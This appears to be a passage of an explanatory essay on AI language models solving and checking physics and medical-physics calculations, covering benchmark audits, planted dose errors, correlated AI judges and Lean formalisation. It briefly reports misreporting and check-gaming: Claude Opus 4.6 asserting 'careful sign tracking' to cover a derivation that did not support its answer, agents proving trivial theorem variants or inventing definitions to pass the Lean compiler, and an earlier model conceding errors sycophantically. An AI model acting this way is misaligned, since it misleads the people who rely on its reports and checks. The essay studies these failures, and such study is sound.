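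Chandra and colleagues then examined the disputed problems more closely and consulted the experts. In every dispute except the curve problem, the expert found and corrected an error in the original solution, and GPT-6 Astra's answer turned out to be right. The model's score on the 50 problems rose from nearly 90 to 98 percent, which implies that about five of the experts' original answers were wrong. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Kagan-Kans that he had written one of them. He now has GPT-6 Astra check one of his old papers every day.

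In their discussion of the results, Chandra and colleagues call the errors "subtle" and do not go through them one by one. Given how contributors made the problems, one likely source is a missed formula. A physicist who changes one parameter in an old calculation has to find every formula that depended on it, including some that entered the code years earlier.

Weaker agents failed in this way on a problem about a black hole. The task was to find its Page time, defined here as the time when two competing surfaces have equal area. The published calculation is for five-dimensional spacetime, but the problem was set in four dimensions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas. When they had no internet access, they calculated lengths instead of areas. Chandra and colleagues think an expert would have found some of the weaker agents' errors obvious. Raju,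 a co-author of the original paper, needed about a day to adapt the calculation correctly.

The people who conceded had the most reason to defend the original answers, which counts in GPT-6 Astra's favour. The request also presupposed that the agent was at fault. An agent that agreed as readily as Claude had with Schwartz would have produced a plausible explanation of its supposed mistakes, and the wrong answers would have stayed in the answer key.

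The comparison could still miss errors that GPT-6 Astra and the expert shared, because the organisers looked for errors only where the two disagreed. A shared error would count as a success for both. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems, which could make such errors more likely. The organisers also discovered after the final runs that some problems did not fully specify their conventions, and they widened the key to accept the choices the agents had made. This was fair to the agents, but the organisers changed the key after seeing the agents' answers.

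About five errors in 50 is a high rate for specialists working on their own subjects. It is a better guide to how often an expert's quick private recalculation goes wrong than to the error rate in published physics, because these were one-off calculations for a test, mostly done without the co-authors, referees and later users who find mistakes in a paper. People usually mean this kind of recalculation when they say that an expert will check the AI's result.

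### How the errors change as language models improve

In a third study from the same autumn, *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 39 language models 75 problems in quantum field theory. The problems range from difficult graduate exercises to easier research questions. Twelve models scored above 95 percent, and GPT-6.1 Sol answered every problem correctly.

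A program that compared formulas accepted only 68 percent of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers as correct. Claude Opus 5, which judged the cases the program couldn't settle, accepted the rest. Three human experts checked a sample of 60 responses and agreed with 98 percent of Opus 5's verdicts on correctness, so the final scores are probably sound.

Liu and colleagues then had Opus 5 classify the wrong answers. They report each class as a share of all errors, separately for the better and the weaker half of the language models. The weaker half made about 24 errors per language model and the better half three or four, so the shares alone can mislead. The last two columns use these totals to convert the shares into rough numbers of errors per language model.

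| Kind of error | Share, weaker half | Share, stronger half | Number each, weaker half | Number each, stronger half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong physics | 47% | 23% | 11 | 0.8 |
| Miscalculation | 19% | 22% | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| Familiar result substituted | 13% | 23% | 3 | 0.8 |
| Wrong quantity or form of answer | 21% | 32% | 5 | 1 |

Every kind of error became rarer, but wrong physics declined by far the most. An expert who checks a strong language model will therefore see a different mix of errors than GPT-4o produced in 2025. Liu and colleagues did not test which errors experts notice, but their examples allow a reasonable guess.

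Wrong physics should be the easiest error to spot. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of GPT-5.6 Sol, had to count the lines in a diagram in which electrons interact through a vector field. Each vertex has one end of a vector line, and an internal line has two ends, so the number of vertices must equal twice the number of internal vector lines plus the number of external ones. Luna left out the factor of two. The simplest diagram, in which two electrons exchange one vector particle, is enough to show the error. It has two vertices and one internal line, but Luna's rule would require two internal lines. Opus 5 classified this as wrong physics, which is debatable because it could also be called a counting slip.

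A miscalculation can be much harder to see. GPT-5.6 Terra, another of the smaller GPT-5.6 models, calculated how strongly a massive vector field interacts with itself because it couples to a heavy Higgs field. The mass of a field is normally read off after writing its kinetic term with a factor of ½. In Terra's variable the factor was 1, and Terra read off the mass without correcting for this. Its Higgs mass and final coupling were both too large by a factor of √2. The answer has the right units and changes in the right way when either mass changes. An expert would have to redo the normalisation to find the error, much as with o3's fourfold error in a particle's lifetime.

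When an AI substitutes a familiar formula for the correct answer, an expert can find the error harder to notice. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had to calculate the conserved charge associated with a certain transformation of the fields. It derived the right expression, Q/e + θeg/8π², where Q and g are electric and magnetic quantities, e is the coupling and θ is a constant of the theory. It then multiplied everything by e, because physicists usually normalise the charge so that the first term is Q. The result is a well-known formula that a specialist would recognise and approve, but the question had fixed the normalisation, so the factor of 1/e should have stayed.

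Claude Opus 5.5 made a similar mistake in the problem set of Chandra and colleagues. While simulating particles in a swirling fluid, it found the relevant paper online and used the paper's starting data instead of the data given in the problem. It did not make this mistake without internet access. In both cases, comparing the answer with the question would have exposed the error, even though the answer agreed with the literature.

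Anyone who knows what they asked for should be able to spot an answer to the wrong question. If the task was to find a mass and the answer is a mass squared, the units are wrong. This last class also includes formatting errors, because Liu and colleagues failed answers that were not in the requested box. Claude Sonnet 5 lost a mark on a correct solution for this reason.

They also looked for correct answers that the accompanying derivation didn't support. On average, 7.2 percent of correct answers had this fault, and the strongest language models had almost none. Claude Opus 4.6 provided a clear case when it calculated the central charge c of a pair of fields, a number that depends on a parameter λ. Its last intermediate expression simplifies to c = 2 for every λ. It then announced "careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)" and wrote down the correct formula,

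c = −12λ² + 12λ − 2.

For λ = 2 this gives −26, a value well known to string theorists, so the usual spot check would confirm the answer without testing the derivation. The 7.2 percent figure is uncertain because the human experts agreed with only 73 percent of Opus 5's verdicts about derivations.

### Problems that someone has already posed

All three studies used questions with a definite answer that a person had already worked out or could work out. Someone had chosen the system, decided what to neglect, and asked for a quantity that known methods can calculate. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist reaches this stage only after building a theory, asking a worthwhile question of it, and turning the question into a calculation. Their impression, which they say they can't quantify, is that current agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when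 the first proves too hard, and tend to dwell on details that physicists find dull.

John Sous, a leader of the Yale audit, argues similarly in *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) that the hardest part is usually deciding which calculation matters. In 1983, Robert Laughlin faced a system of strongly interacting electrons too complicated for any computer to solve. He guessed the form of their joint quantum state from its symmetry and limiting behaviour, at a time when there was no known answer to check the guess against. He later received a Nobel Prize for the explanation that followed.

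The Yale group also tried agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, using methods that had worked on open problems in mathematics. The agents made considerably less progress than in mathematics and did not fully solve any of the physics problems.

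## Late 2026: what language models catch and miss when they do the checking

GPT-6 Astra exposed about five wrong answers by experts, but those errors weren't planted, so nobody knows how many others it missed. A physicist who wants to leave part of the checking to AI needs to know how many errors it misses and how often it rejects correct work. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) measured both for twelve language models, using calculations from hospitals.

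### Planted errors in radiation doses

Before a hospital treats a patient with radiation, a medical physicist calculates how much radiation the machine should deliver. The machine's output is measured in monitor units (MU), so the physicist divides the prescribed dose by the dose that one MU delivers at the treated point. In one of Nusrat's public examples, the prescribed dose is 180 centigray (cGy) per session, and one MU delivers 1.000 cGy under the conditions used to calibrate the machine. A colleague's worksheet multiplies that dose by factors for the size of the beam, the depth of the treated point, and the wedge and tray in the beam's path. The worksheet's result is 0.5678 cGy per MU, which gives 317 MU for the session.

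The worksheet leaves out the correction for distance. The calibration is for a point 101.5 cm from the radiation source, but the treated point is 100 cm away. Intensity falls with the square of the distance, so each MU delivers (101.5/100)² = 1.030 times the calibrated dose, and the correct answer is 307.7 MU. With 317 MU, the patient would receive 3 percent too much radiation in every session.

Nusrat wrote programs that generate such calculations with new numbers each time. Half of the colleague's versions were correct and half contained one planted error. The language model saw the inputs and all the colleague's steps in a worksheet check, but only the inputs and the final number in a result check. Each planted error carried through the later steps, as on a real worksheet, and moved the final result outside a stated tolerance, usually 1 percent. Most language models checked 150 wrong and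 150 correct calculations in each format. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 checked half as many because they were the most expensive to run. The table gives percentages.

| Language model | Own calculations correct | Worksheet: errors found | Worksheet: false alarms | Result only: errors found | Result only: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 100 | 1 | 97 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.7 | 99 | 0 | 97 | 0 |
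| Gemini 4 Argon | 99.5 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 99 | 1 | 99 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.7 | 99 | 2 | 99 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 93.5 | 90 | 3 | 95 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.0 | 100 | 0 | 97 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.0 | 95 | 42 | 92 | 36 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.7 | 83 | 5 | 97 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.8 | 96 | 67 | 90 | 85 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.5 | 82 | 5 | 96 | 39 |
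| Gemma 3 27B | 33.3 | 69 | 61 | 95 | 71 |

Claude Fable 5.1's 90 percent accuracy in its own calculations understates its ability, because Anthropic's safety filter blocked 15 of its 300 answers as suspected hacking and another 11 broke off early. The model was right in 98.5 percent of the calculations it completed.

Fable and the first four language models in the table found nearly all the errors and raised few false alarms. The BMJ's reviewers had found about three in ten, but no physicist has yet taken Nusrat's test. Most of the test's errors were large, and more than half changed the result by over 20 percent. A crude program that did no calculation and only flagged results outside the usual range found 37 percent of the errors, with false alarms on 5 percent of the correct results. The test's inputs were also always right, whereas some real radiotherapy accidents began with wrong data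 entered into a calculation.

Nusrat's answer key also had faults, like the benchmarks that the Yale group audited. The grading program rejected nine calculations by the four best language models. Five of the calculations contained real errors, including three misplaced decimal points. The other four followed an official report on radiation shielding where Nusrat's questions misstated the report or did not specify a factor.

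### Why an absent factor is hard to see

GPT-6 Luna, a small language model that completed the whole test for 64 cents, is more informative than the best models because it missed enough errors to show a pattern. With the worksheet in view, it missed 15 of the 150 errors. Eleven of these were among the 44 errors in which the colleague had left out a factor. It missed only 3 of the 58 other errors in formulas and 1 of the remaining 48.

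If a worksheet divides by a distance instead of its square, a checker can catch the wrong factor by comparing that line with the rule. When a factor is missing, however, every line can be correct as written. In the example above, the worksheet also omits the step that would have calculated the distance correction, and the rest of the arithmetic is right. To find the error, a checker has to write down the complete formula without relying on the worksheet, then notice that the worksheet has one factor fewer.

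Luna also missed small errors more often than large ones. It found 64 percent of the errors that changed the result by less than 5 percent, but 93 percent of those that changed it by more than 20 percent. The factors that people forget are often close to 1, so omitting one often causes only a small error. With only 22 errors below 5 percent, these figures can't show whether Luna missed errors because they were small or because they were omissions.

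Nusrat then tested the missing distance correction by itself, in 20 cases. Luna applied the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations but accepted 16 of the 20 worksheets that left it out. It could evidently make the correction but usually failed to apply it when following somebody else's steps. Nusrat chose this error after seeing the main results, so the follow-up doesn't show how common such failures are.

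This probably explains why Luna found more errors when it saw only the final number than when it saw the worksheet. It had to do the calculation itself, and it included factors that the worksheet lacked. It found 94.7 percent of the errors from the final number and 90.0 percent from the worksheets. That difference could be due to chance, but seven of the final-number checks were unfair because the colleague had reported a different quantity, such as the MU for the whole course of treatment, and the question didn't say which quantity the number was supposed to be. Without those seven, Luna found 98.6 percent of the errors from the final number, and the difference between the two kinds of check is too large to be explained by chance.

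But a checker that recalculates can make new mistakes. Luna's false alarms rose from 5 to 18 out of 150, and in all 18 cases it proposed replacing a correct number with a wrong one.

Recalculation also fails when the checker has the same misconception as the colleague. In the follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5.5 left the distance correction out of all 20 of its own calculations. It then accepted all 20 wrong results and rejected 19 of the 20 correct ones, each time proposing the number without the correction. It sometimes explained that this type of treatment doesn't need the correction. That is true if the hospital calibrates its machine at the treated point, but the questions described a different calibration.

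Claude Opus 5.5 was less consistent. It applied the correction in all 20 of its own calculations and caught the omission in all 20 worksheets, but it accepted 6 of the 20 wrong results when given only the number. It also rejected 6 correct results, 5 of them because it had itself left out the correction, so a tendency to agree with the colleague can't fully explain its mistakes.

Checking only the result can't expose errors that cancel, as in Huang's calculation for iron. Luna made two such errors in its own answers on beam calibration. It used a formula for the wrong kind of beam, which made the dose slightly too low, and an incorrect version of another formula, which made the dose too high. Seven of its 20 answers to the hardest calibration problems were within the tolerance, and four of those seven contained both errors.

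### False alarms when errors are rare

Half of Nusrat's calculations were wrong. Errors are much rarer in real work, so false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms. If 10 calculations in 1,000 were wrong and Luna checked only the results, with the success rates Nusrat measured, it would flag 9 or 10 of the wrong calculations and about 119 of the 990 correct ones. Only 7 percent of its alarms would be real. For Claude Opus 5.5, the share would be 20 percent. GPT-6.1 Sol raised no false alarms on 150 correct results, but 150 cases are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. At that rate, two in three of its alarms would be false.

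A paper contains many statements to check, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. In November 2026, an audit on Casey Handmer's website reported 872 major errors in astrophysics papers, which Claude Opus 5.5 had identified. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) explains that the audit screened about 50,000 papers for signs such as plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, and found very little. The 872 errors came from the 659 papers that Claude checked in detail. If each of those papers made 50 correct statements and Claude wrongly rejected 2 percent of them, the audit would have produced 659 false alarms.

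Greg Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, asked Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, about some of the items. The first concerned a 2015 paper that simulated how the amount of heavy elements in a galaxy depends on its mass. Astronomers infer this amount from the galaxy's light, using conversion rules called calibrations. Claude objected that the simulations matched the observations only because the paper mixed calibrations.

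Torrey thought "match" was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence, and did not consider it an error. Claude's proposed correction relied too heavily on a single calibration, which astronomers generally avoid because individual calibrations are uncertain. Torrey had no obvious motive to defend the 2015 paper, having co-written a paper that criticised its claim.

The fourth item concerned a 2018 paper on simulating exploding stars. Its method divides the momentum of an explosion among the surrounding parcels of gas. Claude objected that the method boosts each parcel's share separately, which breaks the exact conservation of momentum that the paper claims. For example, if two parcels on opposite sides receive +1 and −1, the total is zero. Boosting those shares by factors of 3 and 4 changes them to +3 and −4, and the total to −1.

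Durrett disputes this item too. Whether it is an error depends on exactly what the paper claims to conserve. An objection to the formula can't show whether the error is major, because that depends on how large the imbalance becomes in a real simulation.

Torrey looked at only a few of the 872 items, from papers he already knew, so nobody can work out a false-alarm rate from the dispute. Handmer is not known to have replied publicly to these objections. Durrett's main complaint is that the audit made people spend time correcting the AI's errors, when the AI was meant to correct theirs.

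A smaller audit in mathematics went better. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI reported mistakes in five, and all five were real. One was in a 2023 paper by Castillo-Ramirez and colleagues, where GPT-5.6 Sol found a faulty description in the proof of a theorem. Five is a small sample, and a checker whose reports were right only 55 percent of the time would get five right in a row about once in 20 tries. Still, a mathematician can test an alleged mistake against the definitions, while astronomers may reasonably disagree about how closely a simulation has to match observations.

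In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts examined 316 mistakes that a GPT-5-based checker had reported in published machine-learning papers, and confirmed 83.2 percent of them. The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. If the same share of all its reported mistakes is real, a typical report contains about four real mistakes and one false alarm.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well AI finds errors in studies that evaluate government policies. The best language models found about 30 percent of the errors in early 2025. In July 2026 the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 99 percent on the part of the test with single errors. The paper measured false alarms with an older model, so nobody knows how many GPT-5.6 Sol raised.

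A checker can also catch a minor error and miss a worse one. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) received a note with a counterexample to a lemma in one of their own papers, and suspected that the sender had used AI. The lemma was wrong, but the main theorem didn't need it. The note didn't mention an incorrect description of a key definition earlier in the paper, on which all the later results depended. The paper's referee had apparently missed it too.

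### Reviewing an agent's data analysis stage by stage

Errors in the inputs, which Nusrat's test left out, are a particular danger in data analysis. In *AI-Assisted Analysis of CMS Open Data*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's agent Codex measure how often collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider produce a short-lived particle called the J/ψ. The team behind CMS, one of the collider's detectors, had already published a measurement of this rate. Codex worked in five stages, from reading the earlier papers to estimating the uncertainties, and a physicist reviewed its numbers and plots after each stage before letting it continue.

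One thing to check was the luminosity, which measures how many collisions a data set covers. To get the production rate, physicists divide the number of particles by the luminosity and correct for those the detector missed. The released proton data have a luminosity of 35.0 in the usual units. But the trigger that Codex used, which decides which collisions to record, kept every event it selected for only 3.04 of those units. An agent that used 35.0 would get a rate 11.5 times too small, and checking the later steps would not reveal the cause.

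Another was the convention for the point from which a distance is measured. Some J/ψ particles come directly from the collision and others from the decay of heavier particles a short distance away. Physicists tell them apart by measuring that distance from a reference point. The published analysis of proton collisions uses the centre of the beam, but the one for lead collisions uses the reconstructed position of each collision. Codex therefore had to use a different definition in each of two otherwise similar analyses.

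Codex also had to fit curves to the data and meet numerical criteria, mainly that the fit had settled on a stable best solution. These criteria can't reveal a curve of the wrong shape, such as the straight line that Claude drew through the vibration frequencies of arsenic, so Cui and colleagues also required a visual inspection. Their retrospective sample of 64 errors by the agent includes plot defects that the agent had overlooked. The sample contains only errors that were eventually found, so it can't show what share of errors went unnoticed.

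The final comparison with the published results also needs careful reading, because deviations in opposite directions cancel in an average. Across 39 ranges of momentum and direction, the ratio of the new rate to the published one averages 1.000, but the individual ratios scatter by about 21 percent. Some scatter is expected, because Codex used less than a tenth as much data as the original analysis. For lead collisions, the average ratio was 1.158.

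### When checkers miss the same errors

A second AI checker helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose a calculation contains ten errors and each checker finds 80 percent of them. If the checkers are independent, the chance of both missing a given error is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so on average 0.4 errors remain. If both find the same eight, two errors remain, the same number as with one checker.

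A physicist who judged the pairs by how often their members agree would choose the second pair, even though it is the worse one. Its members agree about all ten errors, while independent checkers would agree about only 6.8 of the ten on average, counting the errors they both find and those they both miss.

GPT-6 Luna checked the calculations in two ways, and the errors it missed in each were nearly independent. It missed 15 errors when it had the worksheet and 8 when it had only the result, but it missed just one error in both checks, close to the 0.8 expected by chance. A physicist who ran both checks and followed up every alarm would have caught 149 of the 150 errors, but would also have had false alarms on 20 of the 150 correct calculations. The independence is partly an artefact, because six of the eight errors that Luna missed in the result checks were in the unfair questions. But the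 tasks also differ, because Luna has to follow a derivation when it checks a worksheet and produce one when it has only the result.

Using different language models for the same task can help less. The three that Schwartz used missed the same terms in his calculation, and three others failed to find the flaw in Hsu's paper without prompting.

The risk is greatest when nobody knows the right answer. In *OpenProblemBench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 82 unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics. Four language models then separately judged every submission without reference solutions. They credited GPT-6 Astra with 15, 13, 9 and 9 solved problems. The judge that counted 15 must disagree with each judge that counted 9 on at least six problems, and one of the two must be wrong each time they disagree.

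Counting disagreements this way gives a minimum number of errors, but it can't find errors in cases where all four judges agree. For instance, all four accepted Astra's proof about an estimate that Linus Pauling devised for the entropy of ice. The proof may well be correct, but the judges could all have overlooked the same gap. Li and colleagues caution that agreement among AI judges doesn't measure the judges' error rate. Some of the attempts the researchers examined had failed because the solver's own checks contained the same mathematical error as its solution.

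The results may also depend on which model is the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted more solutions from the two OpenAI language models than any other judge did, and fewer from each of the other five models. It may be biased toward arguments that resemble its own, or it may detect faults that the other judges miss. Without reference solutions, the counts can't show which explanation is right.

Several studies from 2026 measured how strongly the errors of different language models coincide, though none used derivations in physics. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges was worth only about 2.2 independent ones, and did not do meaningfully better than its best member. A common formula for the effective number of independent votes is

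n/(1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. By this formula, 2.2 effective votes from nine judges correspond to a correlation of about 0.39. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1/r, or about 2.6 votes.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports results from 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority vote did not always choose it.

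Multiple-choice questions exaggerate the overlap in errors somewhat because they offer few wrong options, whereas a wrong answer to a physics calculation can be any number or formula. But errors also coincide in physics calculations, as in Ran and colleagues' problem of the two sliding balls.

Choosing checkers from different companies, or of different types, does not guarantee that their errors will be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with AI systems built specifically for making decisions and found that their errors coincided too. Possible causes include unstated conventions and similar training data, but the study could not determine which were responsible.

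*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) proposes a way to detect some of the errors that language models share, without an answer key. If two models both accept a statement and its negation, they share an error, because one of those must be false. Counting these shared contradictions therefore gives a minimum number of shared errors. The method can't detect a mistake that both models make consistently.

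Nusrat's follow-up contains an example of each kind of mistake. Luna used the distance correction in its own calculations but approved worksheets that omitted it, so comparing its answers would reveal a problem. Claude Sonnet 5.5 omitted the correction from its own calculations and rejected results that included it. If a second language model did the same, comparing answers within or between the two models would not reveal the error. Professional guidelines for radiotherapy recommend a second check with an independent algorithm and independent data. Measuring the dose at the treated point would also reveal the extra 3 percent, regardless of the checkers' answers.

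## The argument at the end of 2026 over how much expert checking is enough

Andreas Karch, who wrote one of the wrong answers that GPT-6 Astra exposed, now runs AI agents around the clock and gives Astra one of his old papers to check each day. "Pretty much every paper that I send it, it has something to say," he told Kagan-Kans in November 2026. Some of those comments may be false alarms, like those Torrey objected to in Claude's audit of astrophysics, so Karch still has to work out which are right.

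Matthew Schwartz uses far more agents. According to Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the same interviews, in October he counted 20 sessions running on his computer. Each had 10 to 20 agents working on a different problem, or 200 to 400 agents in total. Both men get some of their computing free, Karch from OpenAI and Schwartz from Anthropic.

Also in October, the Turkish physicist Emre Onur Kahya reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had reproduced the core of his doctoral thesis in 10 hours. The original had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculation. Kahya could compare Claude's result with the thesis, but there is usually nothing to compare a new result with. For this reason, Suvrat Raju does not plan a second set of test problems. "We've kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do," he told Kagan-Kans. Raju added that people can still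 give an AI open research problems, but that this is no longer an evaluation.

Physicists can therefore produce new calculations much faster than they can check them, and they disagree about which parts still need an expert.

### Checking every step

The most cautious view is that whoever signs a paper has to check every step in it. Schwartz concluded this during his 2025 project with Claude. Jonathan Oppenheim leans toward this view in *Large Language Models*, a blog post from spring 2026. He agrees with the physicist Tobias Osborne that coding agents are like "hyperactive Masters students", fast and relentless but very unreliable, and adds that you need to know the physics well to see where they fail. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, reporting on a panel that included Schwartz, describes systems that speed up research as much as tenfold but still need close supervision by experts.

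The main reason for checking everything is that a language model's errors look like the correct work around them, so readers can't safely choose which steps to skip. A student who is unsure of a step often hedges or asks for help, but Claude wrote its wrong factorization formula as confidently as the right ones.

The other reason is that the author answers for the result. In 2023, arXiv, where physicists post papers before journals publish them, announced that everyone who signs a paper is fully responsible for its contents, however they were generated, and that authors should not list a language model as a co-author. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, took the same position that year. The American Physical Society is still working on a policy statement about AI, an effort led by Sarah Demers of Yale, according to Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI,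 a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026).

Rules like these determine who is to blame for an error, but not how much checking is enough. Hsu took full responsibility for his paper, but its criterion tested the wrong property.

*Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (Young, 2026) suggests that even an attentive expert should check more than once. It describes a long conversation with Claude Opus 4 about a particle detector for a planned 91-kilometre collider near Geneva. Claude proposed a design, and Young, an experienced detector physicist at the SLAC laboratory in California, questioned it one component at a time.

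Young caught several errors during the conversation. One estimate was off by a factor of two, and one argument was circular because the instrument that counts collisions was supposed to monitor its own coverage using the same events it was counting. But later editing of the report by Young, again with AI, turned up inconsistent numbers, unsupported quantitative claims, and framing that did not hold up on closer reading. Even the published version gives the detector's magnetic field as 1.5 to 3 tesla in most passages and 2 to 3 tesla in one, which may be a leftover inconsistency.

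In a conversation, an expert checks whatever the current answer brings to mind. Two contradictory numbers may come up hours apart, and the contradiction is much easier to see once both are written up. Young found that Claude rarely raised concerns unprompted and tended to share the questioner's blind spots. The study supports rereading the finished text, but it doesn't show how much a second reading would find today, because it doesn't count the errors found at each stage and Claude Opus 4 is now an old language model.

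The obvious objection to checking every step is the time it takes. If each of Schwartz's 20 sessions produced one result a month, and each result took him a week to check, a month of output would take him 20 weeks to check. He would have to shut down most of the sessions or stop reading the results closely.

An expert's own recalculation is also less reliable than this view assumes. In most of the disputes over Raju's test problems, the expert was wrong and GPT-6 Astra was right, so an expert who overruled the agent would usually have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Comparing the answers was useful because it made people recheck them.

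### Checking the assumptions and leaving the algebra to machines

Many of the most damaging errors described so far were conceptual rather than algebraic. Schwartz's factorization formula belonged to another system, Hsu's criterion did not test for nonlinearity, and the number 0.27 in Nguyen's program had no meaning in the theory. Some physicists conclude that experts should concentrate on the starting equations, the assumptions and the meaning of every tuned number. Nguyen's rule that an agent must name the physical quantity behind each new parameter follows this approach.

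Young's study also offers some support for it. Claude's first design measured the energy of electrons and photons with a very cold liquefied gas, which has to be kept in an insulated vessel called a cryostat. Young asked how thick the cryostat was. Its walls contained enough material to disturb many particles before they could be measured, which cancelled the liquid's advantage. The revised design uses crystals instead. Rechecking Claude's arithmetic would not have led to this change.

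Proof assistants take the division of labour furthest. In *AxQM*, Yin, Taylor and colleagues (2026) turned most of a standard quantum computing textbook into 1,019 Lean theorems. They argue that once Lean has accepted a proof, a reviewer only has to check whether the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean.

The error that Tooby-Smith found in the 2006 paper on two Higgs fields shows what Lean is good at. The potential energy V depends on the overall size r of the fields and on their relative strengths and phases, which one can picture as a direction k:

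V = rJ₂(k) + r²J₄(k).

The theory is stable only if a single lower limit on V holds for all sizes and directions. The 2006 condition was that, in every direction, either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative. This guarantees that V has a lowest value along each direction, which is −J₂²/(4J₄) where J₂ is negative.

In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, J₂ is k₂ and J₄ is (1 − k₁)², where k₁ and k₂ are two components of k, whose length is at most 1. If k₁ = cos t and k₂ = −sin t for a small angle t, then J₂ is about −t and J₄ is about t⁴/4, so the lowest value of V is about −1/t², or −100 at t = 0.1 and −10,000 at t = 0.01. V has a lower limit in each direction, but no single limit holds for all directions, so the theory is unstable. Checking directions one at a time would never reveal this, even at t = 0, where V is zero for every r.

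The mistake in the 2006 argument was to confuse "one limit for all directions" with "a limit for each direction". Lean won't accept a proof that contains this mistake. But if someone makes the same mistake when stating a theorem, Lean can't detect that the statement differs from what they meant.

Yin and colleagues found such a case in another collection of Lean problems. The task was to prove that the error of a certain method for simulating quantum systems is at most K/m after m steps, where K is a fixed constant. The Lean version allowed a different K for each m, so the theorem is true of any method, even one whose error grows with every step, because K can always be set to m times the error.

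They also give a simpler example. Suppose a student has to show that an object starting from rest with constant acceleration a travels a distance of at²/2 in time t. The student could define "distance travelled" in Lean as at²/2 and prove that it equals at²/2. Lean would accept this, although it leaves out all the physics. A faithful version would start with a position whose second derivative is a, set the initial position and velocity to zero, and derive the formula.

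*MerLean* (2026), which describes a system for translating quantum computing papers into Lean, warns that an AI agent may prove a trivial variation of a theorem or invent a definition just to get past the compiler. The system therefore also translates the Lean code back into ordinary language so that a person can compare it with the paper. *FormalScience* (2026) describes a Lean proof about an electric charge that was correct but skipped all the vector calculus.

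### The committee that checked a theorem's meaning

The largest test of this approach so far concerns Yang–Mills theory, which dates from 1954 and underlies the description of every force except gravity. Physicists calculate with it using approximations and simulations. But as von Hippel explains in *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), on his blog 4gravitons, nobody had proved that the exact theory exists mathematically, as an object satisfying a consistent set of axioms.

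In October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its language models had proved the existence of quantum Yang-Mills theory. The proof is 1,147 pages long, according to Huxiu. OpenAI gave it to the Nobel laureate David Gross, who formed a committee of five to check it. On 3 November, the committee reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that it was checking whether the definitions and problem statements in Lean matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

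By 25 November they had finished with the first part of the material. In a statement that day, Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer settles whether such a proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced." The theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's proof passed them.

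A theorem of this kind can be too weak. For example, if it stated only that some quantum theory in four dimensions satisfies the axioms, a theory of particles that never interact would be enough to prove it. Douglas and other colleagues had already formalised such a theory in Lean.

This kind of check takes expert time, and the committee needed nearly a month for one announced result. Buzzard (2025), a mathematician who leads a large Lean project, gives another example of how hard definitions can be. In an earlier project to formalise a theorem by Peter Scholze, the Lean community took six months to formalise an eight-page proof about fairly elementary objects. The ten lines connecting those objects to the theorem Scholze had posed took more than a year. Buzzard has always opposed trusting AI to formalise definitions.

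Krippendorf and colleagues describe two ways to build trust in a definition. Someone other than its author can review it, or other people can use it in many later proofs, where a mistake would probably cause problems. AI weakens the first because it can write huge amounts of Lean code that no human has read, but it can strengthen the second by generating many tests that a wrong definition would fail. The library of Yin and colleagues reuses definitions heavily. For the median textbook item, at least one other item shares 84 percent of the definitions and results it depends on. Reuse is weaker evidence if the same AI wrote all the proofs, since it may have misunderstood a definition the same way each time.

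The main difficulty with checking only the assumptions is that many of them are made during the calculation. Someone may replace sin θ with θ halfway through a derivation, or pick an energy limit while running a program, as Claude did in the calculation for iron. An expert who approved the starting equations and then looked only at the result would miss both.

Lean helps here because it requires such assumptions to be stated. Krippendorf and colleagues recommend stating physical assumptions as hypotheses rather than adding them to Lean's axioms, because incompatible axioms would undermine every result that depends on them. But physicists do most of their calculations outside Lean, where a language model does the algebra and doesn't have to list its assumptions. GPT-5.6 Terra got a factor of √2 wrong in ordinary algebra of this kind.

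### Leaving the checking to machines

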